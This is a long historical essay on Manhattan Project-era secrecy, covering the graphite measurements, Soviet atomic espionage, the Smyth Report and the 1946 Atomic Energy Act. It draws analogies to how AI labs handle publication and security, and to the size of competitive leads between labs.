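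Joliot-Curie also refused to join Szilard's secrecy scheme, which needed every capable laboratory to agree. His team published two papers in *Nature*, on 18 March and 22 April 1939, and the second estimated that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project. Grace concludes that the French publication led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes.

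The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976). By then almost all fission papers came from America, where one committee could review them before publication. On Szilard's advice, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner held back a paper on what became the plutonium bomb. One important paper, on the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, was still published, and other physicists protested.

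The system also gave scientists a reason to cooperate, because they could keep quiet without losing their claim to have been first. Fermi and Joliot-Curie had wanted credit for their discoveries, which Ord calls a conflict of interest. Glenn Seaborg's group in California sent its letters on plutonium to the *Physical Review* but let the journal hold them until the war ended. According to Inference (2021), the journal printed one in 1946 with the date it was received and a note that the authors had withheld it voluntarily.

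### What graphite was for

A splitting nucleus releases fast neutrons, which are poor at splitting uranium-235. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many of these neutrons before they reach one of the rare uranium-235 atoms. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. A moderator is a material placed among the uranium to slow the neutrons, which lose speed as they bounce off its light atoms. It must not absorb many of them, which rules out ordinary water. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, works well. So does carbon, if it is pure enough, and graphite is a convenient form of carbon.

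With a good moderator, natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction without anyone first separating out uranium-235. The reactor also turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract. By Ord's reckoning, the American uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb, so a working reactor was the cheaper way to get bomb material. Graphite mattered because it could moderate a reactor that made plutonium. Aschenbrenner calls it a moderator for a bomb, but a bomb uses fast neutrons and has no moderator.

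Boron is the harmful impurity in graphite because it absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, told the German army in March 1940 that a reactor could barely tolerate one boron atom for every million carbon atoms. Ordinary industrial graphite contained more boron than that.

### The measurements in New York and Heidelberg

Fermi and Herbert Anderson made their measurement at Columbia in April 1940, using about four tons of commercial graphite. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will capture a neutron as an area called a cross section, and a smaller one makes a better moderator. Fermi and Anderson got 3.0 millibarns and wrote up the result that September. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep it secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but eventually gave in.

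In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested Siemens graphite in Heidelberg. They lowered a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across into a tank of water and measured how many slow neutrons from the water entered it. They calculated that carbon had a cross section of 7.5 millibarns, give or take one. Another German physicist had calculated that a carbon reactor would not multiply neutrons at all if the cross section was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that graphite would hardly work without enriched uranium.

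Bothe did consider impurities. He burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash that remained. The ash absorbed far too few neutrons to explain his result, so he attributed the result to the carbon itself. But much of the boron had escaped during the burning.

Aschenbrenner's account of what followed is common. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the American government might restrict AI, quotes a history from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that gives the same account. Its author suggests that German work might have gone very differently had the Germans seen the American figures. Ord also treats the German measurement as a serious obstacle, though he notes that the British made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them.

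Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) reviewed wartime reports and letters from both sides for *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* and found that the two laboratories had been in much the same position. Fermi also burned some graphite in January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, and he too found less than half of the expected absorption in the ash. Szilard guessed that the boron had escaped with the smoke. An expert at National Carbon, the company testing the graphite, told him this was unlikely, for much the same reason that Bothe had given. Park and colleagues think the 3.0 that Fermi had kept secret was partly due to errors in his method, since his graphite was impure and should have given a higher figure. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

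Szilard himself was unsure about graphite. In February 1941 he wrote that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising. A supply of unusually clean petroleum coke settled the matter. American firms made graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and the Speer company had found the clean supply at a refinery in Pennsylvania. In May 1942 Fermi's team tested graphite made from it and measured a multiplication factor of 0.995, meaning each generation of neutrons was almost as large as the one before. The reaction sustains itself at a factor of 1.

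The government then took over National Carbon's production. The company raised its furnaces from 2,400 to about 3,000 degrees Celsius and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. Fermi's reactor in Chicago started on 2 December 1942, the day the last shipment arrived.

### What the German army knew

German scientists discovered the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle, who worked with Joos, reported in April 1941 that Bothe's graphite contained between two and ten boron atoms per million and that this might account for the whole discrepancy. He also suggested, as Szilard had, that some of the boron had escaped during the burning. By March 1942 he had narrowed his estimate to between six and eight atoms per million.

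The army knew this when it chose heavy water. In its review of February 1942, officials mentioned the boron and accepted that Bothe's figure for carbon was probably too high, but they ruled graphite out because they thought purifying it further was practically impossible. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, argued similarly in 2000 that the Germans knew about the impurity and that pure enough graphite would have cost them too much.

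Germany was also short of coke, which it needed to make steel. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025) explains that the German graphite industry used coal products, which contain more boron than the Pennsylvania coke. Heavy water also looked better on technical grounds. One German calculation gave it ten times the neutron multiplication of carbon for the same amount of uranium, and Germany had captured the plant in Norway that produced nearly all the world's supply. According to the historian Mark Walker, whom Park and colleagues cite, after the defeat outside Moscow in December 1941 the army would support nuclear work only if it promised a use in the foreseeable future. The army handed the project to the education ministry in 1942.

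Fermi's paper might still have made some difference. Heisenberg had already assumed 3 millibarns for carbon in his own theory, so an American measurement of the same value would have strengthened Hanle's case. In a 1947 letter translated by Park and colleagues, a former director of the Siemens graphite works told Heisenberg that his factory could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, if anyone had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably right and blamed the authorities for their lack of interest. The director had his firm's reputation to defend, and supplying purer samples to a laboratory would not show that the factory could supply the hundreds of tons that Fermi's reactor needed. But if he was right, news of an American success might have led someone to ask.

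Park and colleagues call the German decision a "rational consequence", which seems a little generous, because the army ruled out purer graphite without asking the factory that would have made it. Even so, the paper's evidence is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's claim that choosing heavy water was the fatal mistake. A German graphite reactor would have needed scarce coke, a way to remove the boron and a government willing to pay for both, none of which Fermi's paper would have supplied.

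Even with good graphite, the German project would have had other problems. The Nazis had driven many of the best physicists out of Germany, and the state spent far less than the Americans did. Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the Norwegian heavy water plant. Heisenberg's group arranged its uranium in plates for years, although cubes spread through the moderator work better and a rival German group had already tried cubes. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, in Physics Today, describes the group's last experiment, in a cave in southern Germany in 1945, where they hung 664 uranium cubes in heavy water and still fell short of a chain reaction.

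Grace seems about right that Szilard's efforts probably made delays to the German project more likely, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked her conclusions, though the later work on graphite fits them well.

The layout of the uranium in a reactor is a better example of a secret that worked. Fermi and Szilard saw in July 1939 that lumps of uranium would work better than an even mixture, and Szilard soon arrived at the lattice. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures and concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, so building one was out of their reach. They learned otherwise from spies in 1943 and then, Ord writes, worked out the lattice almost immediately. The idea was easy to use but hard to notice, and they went without it for nearly three years. How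 much this delayed them is uncertain, because the German invasion had interrupted their research anyway.

### Flerov and the empty journals

American secrecy led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to conclude that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, a result Szilard had not intended. In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and they announced it in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed at Voronezh, went to the university library to look for responses in the foreign journals. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own bomb project.

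Ord writes that the Soviets drew this conclusion in 1940, which is probably too early. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, dates Flerov's library visit and letter to 1942. Stalin's government ordered new work on uranium that September, but the letter may not have been the reason, since Soviet spies had already sent home British documents on the bomb. The programme that followed was small, with about twenty scientists and thirty support staff in 1943.

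Flerov learned only that the Americans took the bomb seriously, not how to moderate a reactor or arrange the uranium. Ord argues that this kind of information can be very valuable, because a government that doubts whether a weapon is possible hesitates to spend heavily on it. American secrecy hid the methods but revealed the effort, and Ord isn't sure that the Americans could realistically have avoided this. They might have done better to keep publishing harmless papers under the same names, but that would have taken time from physicists who had little to spare.

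Open publication didn't guarantee that a rival would benefit, because busy laboratories often miss a result until they know what to look for. Soviet physicists published good figures for graphite and heavy water in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that could have used them seem not to have noticed. The Soviets overlooked the neptunium paper in the same journal until their spies drew attention to plutonium three years later.

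### AI labs that stopped publishing

AI companies used to publish much of what they discovered. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. In 2022 DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results on how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its long technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected their lead over everyone else to grow if they kept those advances secret.

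Szilard wanted to keep results from one government, while an AI company also wants to keep them from rival labs. Fermi's group shared its withheld results with others on the American project and with the British, who learned of their own graphite error that way. Rival AI companies have no such arrangement. Their researchers also don't get the kind of dated receipt that let Seaborg's group claim the discovery of plutonium in 1946, so they have more reason to talk, or to leave for a place where they can publish.

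Flerov's kind of inference is less useful against AI companies, because they advertise. The public knows which companies are building large models, and each new product shows how well their methods work. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it explained that it had used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It also showed that the results improved with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained it. DeepSeek may already have been working on this approach, but after o1 it knew that the approach was worth the money.

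A commercial lab can't easily keep that sort of secret, since customers won't pay for an ability they have never seen. It can hide the details, and the graphite case suggests which ones are worth hiding. A rival who, like Bothe, tried a method, made a mistake and gave up would gain most from learning that someone else got it to work. But an AI lab with spare chips can often repeat a small experiment in days, whereas Bothe needed tons of a material that Germany could hardly make. Secrecy should therefore protect a method longest when it works only at very large scale, where every failed attempt costs millions.

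Published names can also help a rival. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone listed as an author on Google's paper about its Gemini model and offered them senior jobs. If that is true, the author list helped ByteDance recruit even though the paper revealed few methods. A lab could prevent this by no longer naming its staff, but withholding only one team's names would show outsiders which team mattered, repeating the mistake that Flerov noticed.

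Some people want the government to decide what the labs may publish. Mark and Scher compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science and consider classifying them by law. They warn that American courts would probably treat this as censorship in advance and allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Szilard's scheme avoided that problem because it was voluntary, but it worked only after the French had dropped out of the race. Germany invaded France in 1940, and Joliot-Curie's colleagues fled to England with their heavy water. An agreement among American AI labs today would leave out DeepSeek and every other Chinese company that publishes its methods. It could keep American discoveries from those companies but could not stop them from making and publishing their own.

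## Soviet espionage at Los Alamos and the bomb of 1949

Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos and several other sites, though German spies never did. The bomb the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was almost a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Both sides in the argument over AI lab security cite this espionage, and disagree mostly about how much time it saved the Soviet Union.

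### Groves's security system

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, considered compartmentalisation the heart of security. At Oak Ridge, young women watched dials all day without knowing that they were separating uranium. Ord estimates that around half a million people worked on the project at some point. Few of them knew enough to give much away.

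Los Alamos needed other measures, because many of its scientists had to know what they were building. The army put the laboratory on a remote plateau, and residents received their mail at a post-office box in Santa Fe. Security officers read the mail, listened to telephone calls and followed senior scientists, including Oppenheimer. Some agents worked under cover. According to the project's official history, as described by the Federation of American Scientists, one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years and others posed as exterminators and gamblers.

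Officers also looked into workers' pasts, mainly for links to the Communist Party, but Groves made exceptions for people he needed. Oppenheimer's wife and brother had both been party members. In July 1943 Groves ordered his officers to clear Oppenheimer anyway, because he thought him essential to the project.

The Manhattan Project's security system worked against Germany and Japan. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Department of Energy, German physicists heard rumours and suspected that the Allies had a bomb project, but learned nothing more. Security officers also caught some Soviet sources. In February 1943 they discovered that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley, so they put the physicists under surveillance and had the army draft some of them to remove them from secret work. In 1944 the project dismissed another Berkeley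 scientist and several employees of its Chicago laboratory.

The same methods caught nobody at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Part of the reason may be that Groves's officers were mostly guarding against the Germans. The main purpose of much of the secrecy was to keep Germany from learning about the bomb (Wellerstein, 2013, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*). The Soviet Union was an ally, and the United States was shipping it huge quantities of equipment under Lend-Lease. Many educated people in America and Britain admired it. Most of the atomic spies volunteered, rarely for money.

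### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence later that year. The British had cleared him before he came to America, and Groves accepted their clearance. From August 1944 he worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he helped calculate how the implosion bomb would behave. Compartmentalisation did not stop him, because he needed almost everything he passed on for his own work.

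Klaus Fuchs gave his courier, Harry Gold, a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet sources were so good by then that a memorandum that reached Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, gave the date of the first American test as 10 July 1945 and its expected power as five kilotons. The test took place six days later, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as predicted. In his confession of January 1950, Fuchs said he had divided his mind into compartments so that he could be a sincere friend to the colleagues he was deceiving.

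Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old Harvard graduate and the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in New York in the autumn of 1944 and offered to help. He described the implosion bomb and the purification of plutonium. His information was less detailed than Fuchs's, but he spied independently of Fuchs, so Moscow could compare their reports.

David Greenglass was an army machinist who worked on the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inwards on the plutonium. He was a communist, and his wife carried information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of Soviet sources. Greenglass passed on what he knew about the lenses and the initiator, a small device at the centre of the bomb that starts the chain reaction. Compartmentalisation probably limited him, since a machinist saw parts of the bomb but not the calculations behind it.

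Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, also gave the Soviets samples of enriched uranium. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who he was. Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, passed on information about the bomb's design. Historians identified him only decades later, as The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). One Soviet estimate put all the material they received at 10,000 typewritten pages.

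American code-breakers exposed Fuchs by reading old Soviet cables in an operation called Venona. He confessed five months after the Soviet test. The cables also pointed to Hall, but he admitted nothing under questioning, and the government dropped the case because it did not want to reveal in court that it could read the cables.

OSTI's history concludes that nobody could realistically have kept Soviet spies out altogether, given the size of their network and the number of sympathisers. Stricter political vetting might have excluded Fuchs and Greenglass, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer and perhaps other physicists whom the project could not easily replace.

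Security agencies have since tried to watch insiders more closely. The NSA's former chief risk officer told AI Frontiers that the agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions after Edward Snowden took its documents in 2013. Such a rule would make it much harder for one employee to copy a file of model weights, but it would have done less to stop Fuchs, who wrote his reports by hand.

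### From a stolen design to a working bomb

Information alone did not start a Soviet project. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the British finding that a bomb was feasible, but Moscow did not act on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap. A year later Stalin's government ordered the small research effort that Igor Kurchatov, a physicist from Leningrad, came to lead. Kurchatov read the British report and judged that very good physicists had written it. In a letter that the Carnegie Corporation (1995) quotes, he wrote that the intelligence had supplied "very important guidelines for our research".

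In 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, learned from spies that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb. Klaus Fuchs later told the Soviets about a problem they could not have measured themselves, because they had no plutonium to test. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. If a gun fired two pieces of this plutonium together, the neutrons would start the reaction too early and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos discovered how serious this was in 1944, when it tested its first plutonium from a reactor, and had to abandon its plutonium gun and use implosion instead.

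Even with a complete design, the Soviets needed about six kilograms of plutonium. David Holloway, in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation (2018), estimates that the whole Soviet project had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Hiroshima led Stalin to expand the project. On 20 August 1945 he set up a special committee under Beria, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

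The worst shortage was of uranium. The simplest graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 Kurchatov had a couple of tonnes. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where the rest would come from. That spring, a team of Soviet physicists had gone to Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building his first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany. Others opened mines in Central Asia, where prisoners did the digging, according to The New York Review of Books.

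Kurchatov started his first reactor, a small experimental one in Moscow, in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb was at a plant near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, which the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* calls Combine 817. It started in June 1948 and soon broke down. It was probably shut for much less than the year Holloway recalls, because the bomb was tested only 14 months after the reactor started. The Soviets also tried to enrich uranium but had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

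Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the Soviets didn't test one until August 1949. He and Yulii Khariton, who led the design laboratory, had chosen to copy the American bomb because Stalin wanted one quickly and they knew that the design worked. They also had personal reasons to be careful, because Beria didn't trust his scientists. Straight after the explosion, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

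By 1951 the Soviet project employed over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium. This workforce, which espionage could not supply, was larger than the Manhattan Project's over its whole life.

### The American forecasts

Hardly anybody in Washington expected a Soviet bomb by 1949. Gordin collected the forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury traced the CIA's in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

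| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected wait for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | Three years for the science and five for the industry, or longer at a peacetime pace |
| Szilard, to Congress | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz | 1946 | Five years, so about 1951 |
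| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | 1948 | Until 1952 at least, possibly 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Until mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA repeated its forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

Groves based his estimates partly on what he knew. An Anglo-American trust had bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy couldn't manage the industrial work even if Soviet physicists mastered the science. Gordin shows that Groves was right about what would cause the delays. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Groves did not foresee that Stalin would starve the rest of the economy to pay for the bomb.

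The CIA made the same mistake about uranium, despite evidence to the contrary. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of metal. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore to need that much calcium. Steury thinks the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys too much because most of them had scientific backgrounds and were used to hard data.

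Secrecy made American forecasts of the Soviet bomb worse, because agencies could not freely share what they knew and few people had heard of the uranium monopoly. Gordin adds that Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project but seems to have left it out of his estimates.

### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. OSTI's history gives "at least 12-18 months", and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says a year or two. Ord reports the same range and adds that Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known histories of the bomb, puts it at two years. These estimates are less independent than they seem, because the OSTI figure comes from Holloway's book and a history based on KGB files, and Ord cites only Rhodes. The Carnegie Corporation summarises Holloway's view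 more loosely, as "months or even years".

Rhodes gets his two years mainly from the 29 months between March 1943, when Soviet physicists learned about plutonium from spies, and August 1945, when he assumes they would otherwise have learned of it from the official American account of the project. Knowing earlier may have saved less time than that, because for most of those months Kurchatov had far too little uranium to build a reactor. Soviet physicists might also have worked out the plutonium route themselves before August 1945, as German physicists did in July 1940 and the British did in early 1941.

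The bomb's design is a better argument for a saving of that size. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. If its physicists had worked on that bomb from the start, the first Soviet test might have come in 1951, two years later than it did. But some of them had learned to build bombs by reconstructing the American one, and they might have been slower without that experience. They also spent time checking stolen results that they did not entirely trust. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all of the work themselves.

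The plutonium was ready in the summer of 1949, so stealing the design saved time only if Soviet physicists working alone would still have been designing the bomb then, as they probably would have been. Without Fuchs, they might have planned a plutonium gun, learned from the Urals reactor's first samples that spontaneous fission in plutonium-240 made a gun unworkable, and had to start on implosion in 1948 or 1949. Los Alamos needed about a year for that step with far better resources. But two Soviet physicists, Flerov and Petrzhak, had discovered spontaneous fission, so the Soviet team might have suspected the problem early.

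It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, with the lower figure easier to defend. On that estimate, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without any spies. Bethe and Seitz's forecast, which ignored spying, would have been nearly right. Groves told the Senate to expect 15 or 20 years, which would have been badly wrong even with perfect security at Los Alamos.

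### A lead of years and a lead of months

The blog essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* argues that if Aschenbrenner is right that AI will be the greatest weapon ever built, matching the Manhattan Project's security is not enough, because the Soviet Union had at least three spies at Los Alamos and had its own bomb four years after the United States. The four years are a poor measure of the harm from espionage, since the Soviets would have needed only five or six without it. The spies themselves are stronger evidence for the essay's argument, because a lab that copied Groves's fences and censors but hired as broadly as he did should expect a spy like Hall.

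*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Rhodes's book. Barak argues that keeping the project's existence secret did not prevent an arms race, because Soviet, German and Japanese physicists guessed it when papers on fission stopped appearing in journals. He accepts that technical details were worth stealing, such as those of reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can stop a reactor, and he repeats Rhodes's estimate that espionage saved the Soviets two years. He also thinks that secrecy sped up the race after the war, because inflated estimates of Soviet strength helped those who wanted the hydrogen bomb. That may be true of the debate after 1949, but until then American estimates were too low.

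Neither position settles how much a year or two matters. Groves would have called the secrecy a success, since by Wellerstein's account he wanted it mainly to delay a rival. The US nuclear monopoly lasted four years and would have lasted five or six with perfect security, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

The gaps in AI are much shorter. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1, and Chinese labs have generally trailed the best American models by months. If spying shortened a six-month lead by the same proportion as in the Soviet case, four or five months would remain, and few people would reorganise an industry to recover the one or two months lost. But the Soviet Union still had to build mines and reactors, whereas a rival with enough chips could close the whole gap as soon as it had copied the finished weights and got them running. Theft can do no more than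 close the gap, so perfect security for a six-month lead protects at most six months.

Whether six months matters depends on how AI develops. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could decide a war, the case for security is strong, and espionage that saved a rival a year, as it did the Soviets, would be a catastrophe. If AI improves steadily and spreads through the economy over many years, a rival that catches up six months early gains something, but probably not enough to justify restrictions that slow the leader by six months.

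Ord doubts that the leading AI developer would have time to build more powerful AI first and leave the work on controlling it until just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. He thinks that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would be close behind, so he concludes that safety research has to go on alongside the rest. He admits that the Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, such as a ready supply of sympathisers, but suspects that a belief in open technology could have a similar effect today.

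The Soviet bomb supports Ord's argument less directly than it seems to. Moscow had the implosion design within months of the first American test but still needed almost four years to test a bomb of its own. Ideas leaked as fast as Ord says, but the Soviet Union was not "only just behind" until it had the plutonium. If chips are as hard to get as plutonium was, an AI lab could lose its ideas and still keep a useful lead.

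The hydrogen bomb supports Ord better. Fuchs gave Moscow an early American design in 1948, but it was a dead end that the Americans also dropped. As far as Holloway can tell from the documents, Soviet physicists found the working principle on their own. They tested it in November 1955, three years after the Americans, compared with a four-year gap for the first bomb, which they had copied. By then they had reactors, uranium and a trained workforce. A capable rival can stay close without stealing much, so Ord's advice holds even if security is better than he expects.

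Aschenbrenner wants the leader in AI to guard its lead well, so that it has time to slow down and make its systems safe. For this to work, the leader has to know how long its lead is. In August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the United States probably had almost four years left.

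## The Smyth Report and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released a book about how it had made the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, chair of Princeton's physics department, had written it for General Groves, whose officers were reading the mail at Los Alamos. Smyth recalled in an article for the IAEA that Truman approved the release on the advice of Groves, the war secretary Henry Stimson and others. The Smyth Report had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's 2021 review of Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. By then Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed far less openness.

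### What Groves let Smyth publish

Smyth described how the project was organised, the physics of the chain reaction and the main methods of producing enriched uranium and plutonium. He gave only a bare outline of how a bomb is put together and left out implosion. Groves also had him cut the metallurgy of plutonium and some of the chemistry, because an ordinary scientist without special supplies would find that work extremely hard. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin explained that these cuts followed a rule that Smyth could publish only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within one or two years.

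Groves wanted the report mainly to control what became public. After Hiroshima, reporters were asking questions and thousands of project workers were going home. Without an official account, he expected the workers to reveal secrets in interviews and in quarrels over credit. He had Smyth name more people because those with public credit would have less need to talk. In his foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also wanted a record of how the project had spent its money, according to the physicist Jeremy Bernstein in *Secrets*.

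Smyth had a different motive. He thought citizens could not make wise decisions about atomic weapons unless the engineers and scientists among them understood the subject well enough to explain it. He later called it curious that two opposite lines of reasoning had led to the same conclusion.

### Technical details or the general outline

*Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) recounts Leo Szilard's complaint that the Smyth Report showed other nations the road they would have to travel. Groves believed that the valuable secrets were technical details, such as the design of the implosion bomb, and that outsiders would soon learn the general outline from the newspapers anyway. His critics thought the outline was more valuable than the details. A team that knows which methods work can usually work out the details as it goes, whereas a team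 without the outline may spend years on a method that fails.

Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. He told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets could learn from public sources how many plants to build, how the processes fitted together and what factory workers needed to know. They translated the Smyth Report quickly and distributed it widely, but Beria showed the stolen American papers only to the heads of large laboratories and their deputies, who had to sign a promise not to spread them. The thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project after Hiroshima therefore learned from the Smyth Report.

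By deleting a sentence from the Smyth Report after the book was already on sale, the censors marked it as important. In the first edition, Smyth wrote that unforeseen poisoning by fission products had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. The edition that Princeton University Press published a month later omitted the sentence. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they put the sentence back. The American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the texts in 1948 and concluded that the Soviets had certainly noticed the deletion.

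The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel defends Groves's choice, arguing that nobody could have kept basic science or the outline of such huge industrial projects secret, and that other countries still had to fill in the details. Bernstein adds that Smyth mainly revealed how hard it was to make the material for a bomb. Kurchatov had known about the plutonium route from spies since 1943, so he can have learned little about it from the book. The book was most useful for training people, and it probably saved less time than the one or two years usually credited to the spies, because a shortage of uranium held the Soviet project back more than a lack of textbooks did.

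If Gordin is right, OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning had worked for o1 may likewise have helped rivals more than withholding the details hindered them.

### Restricted data

Politicians at first put little value on the written secrets. Shapin reports that in September 1945 Truman told his secretary of state there was no "precious secret" to steal. Two months later Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should guard their practical production methods, which scientists and diplomats could not pass on by "sending over formulas". Scientists told Congress how much had already been published.

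Congress nevertheless wrote a very broad secrecy law. In February 1946, while senators were still working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and they turned a section that had encouraged the sharing of information into one that restricted it. They defined restricted data as all data concerning three subjects:

- the manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of fissile material;
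- the use of fissile material to produce power.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, restricted data was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. Ordinary classified information becomes secret when an official marks it so, but restricted data is secret from the start, whoever produces it, so lawyers later called it "born secret". Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Someone who only had reason to believe that passing it on would harm the country, or help a foreign one, could go to prison for up to ten years.

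Wellerstein told D'Agostino that about three people probably drafted and proofread the restricted data clause, and that the whole classification system was based on guidelines from about seven people. Shapin concludes that the Act sought to guard knowledge rather than material. This is slightly overstated, because Congress also gave the commission ownership of all fissile material and the plants that made it.

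Scientists had campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy. The War Department had backed an earlier bill that would have allowed serving officers to run the programme, but under the Act five civilian commissioners took over from the army on 1 January 1947. The commissioners kept the secrets at least as strictly as Groves had, and they had more trouble with private authors, who had not signed secrecy agreements. Censoring a popular article about the bomb confirmed that it contained real secrets, and approving one seemed to confirm its contents, so the commission settled on "no comment".

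Prosecutors have seldom used the Act against people who leaked restricted data, because a trial can expose the secret further. Mark and Scher note that when the FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to Israel, including restricted data on nuclear weapons, prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of a violation of the Act.

### The end of cooperation with Britain

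The Act made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The commission could not share restricted data on industrial uses with any country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Soviet Union rejected the American control plan, so no such safeguards were set up and the ban stayed in force. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in a secret memorandum of September 1944 that their countries would keep working together after the war. Few members of Congress knew about the memorandum when they voted, so excessive secrecy inside the American government helped to break a promise to Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the Act, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if he had seen the agreement.

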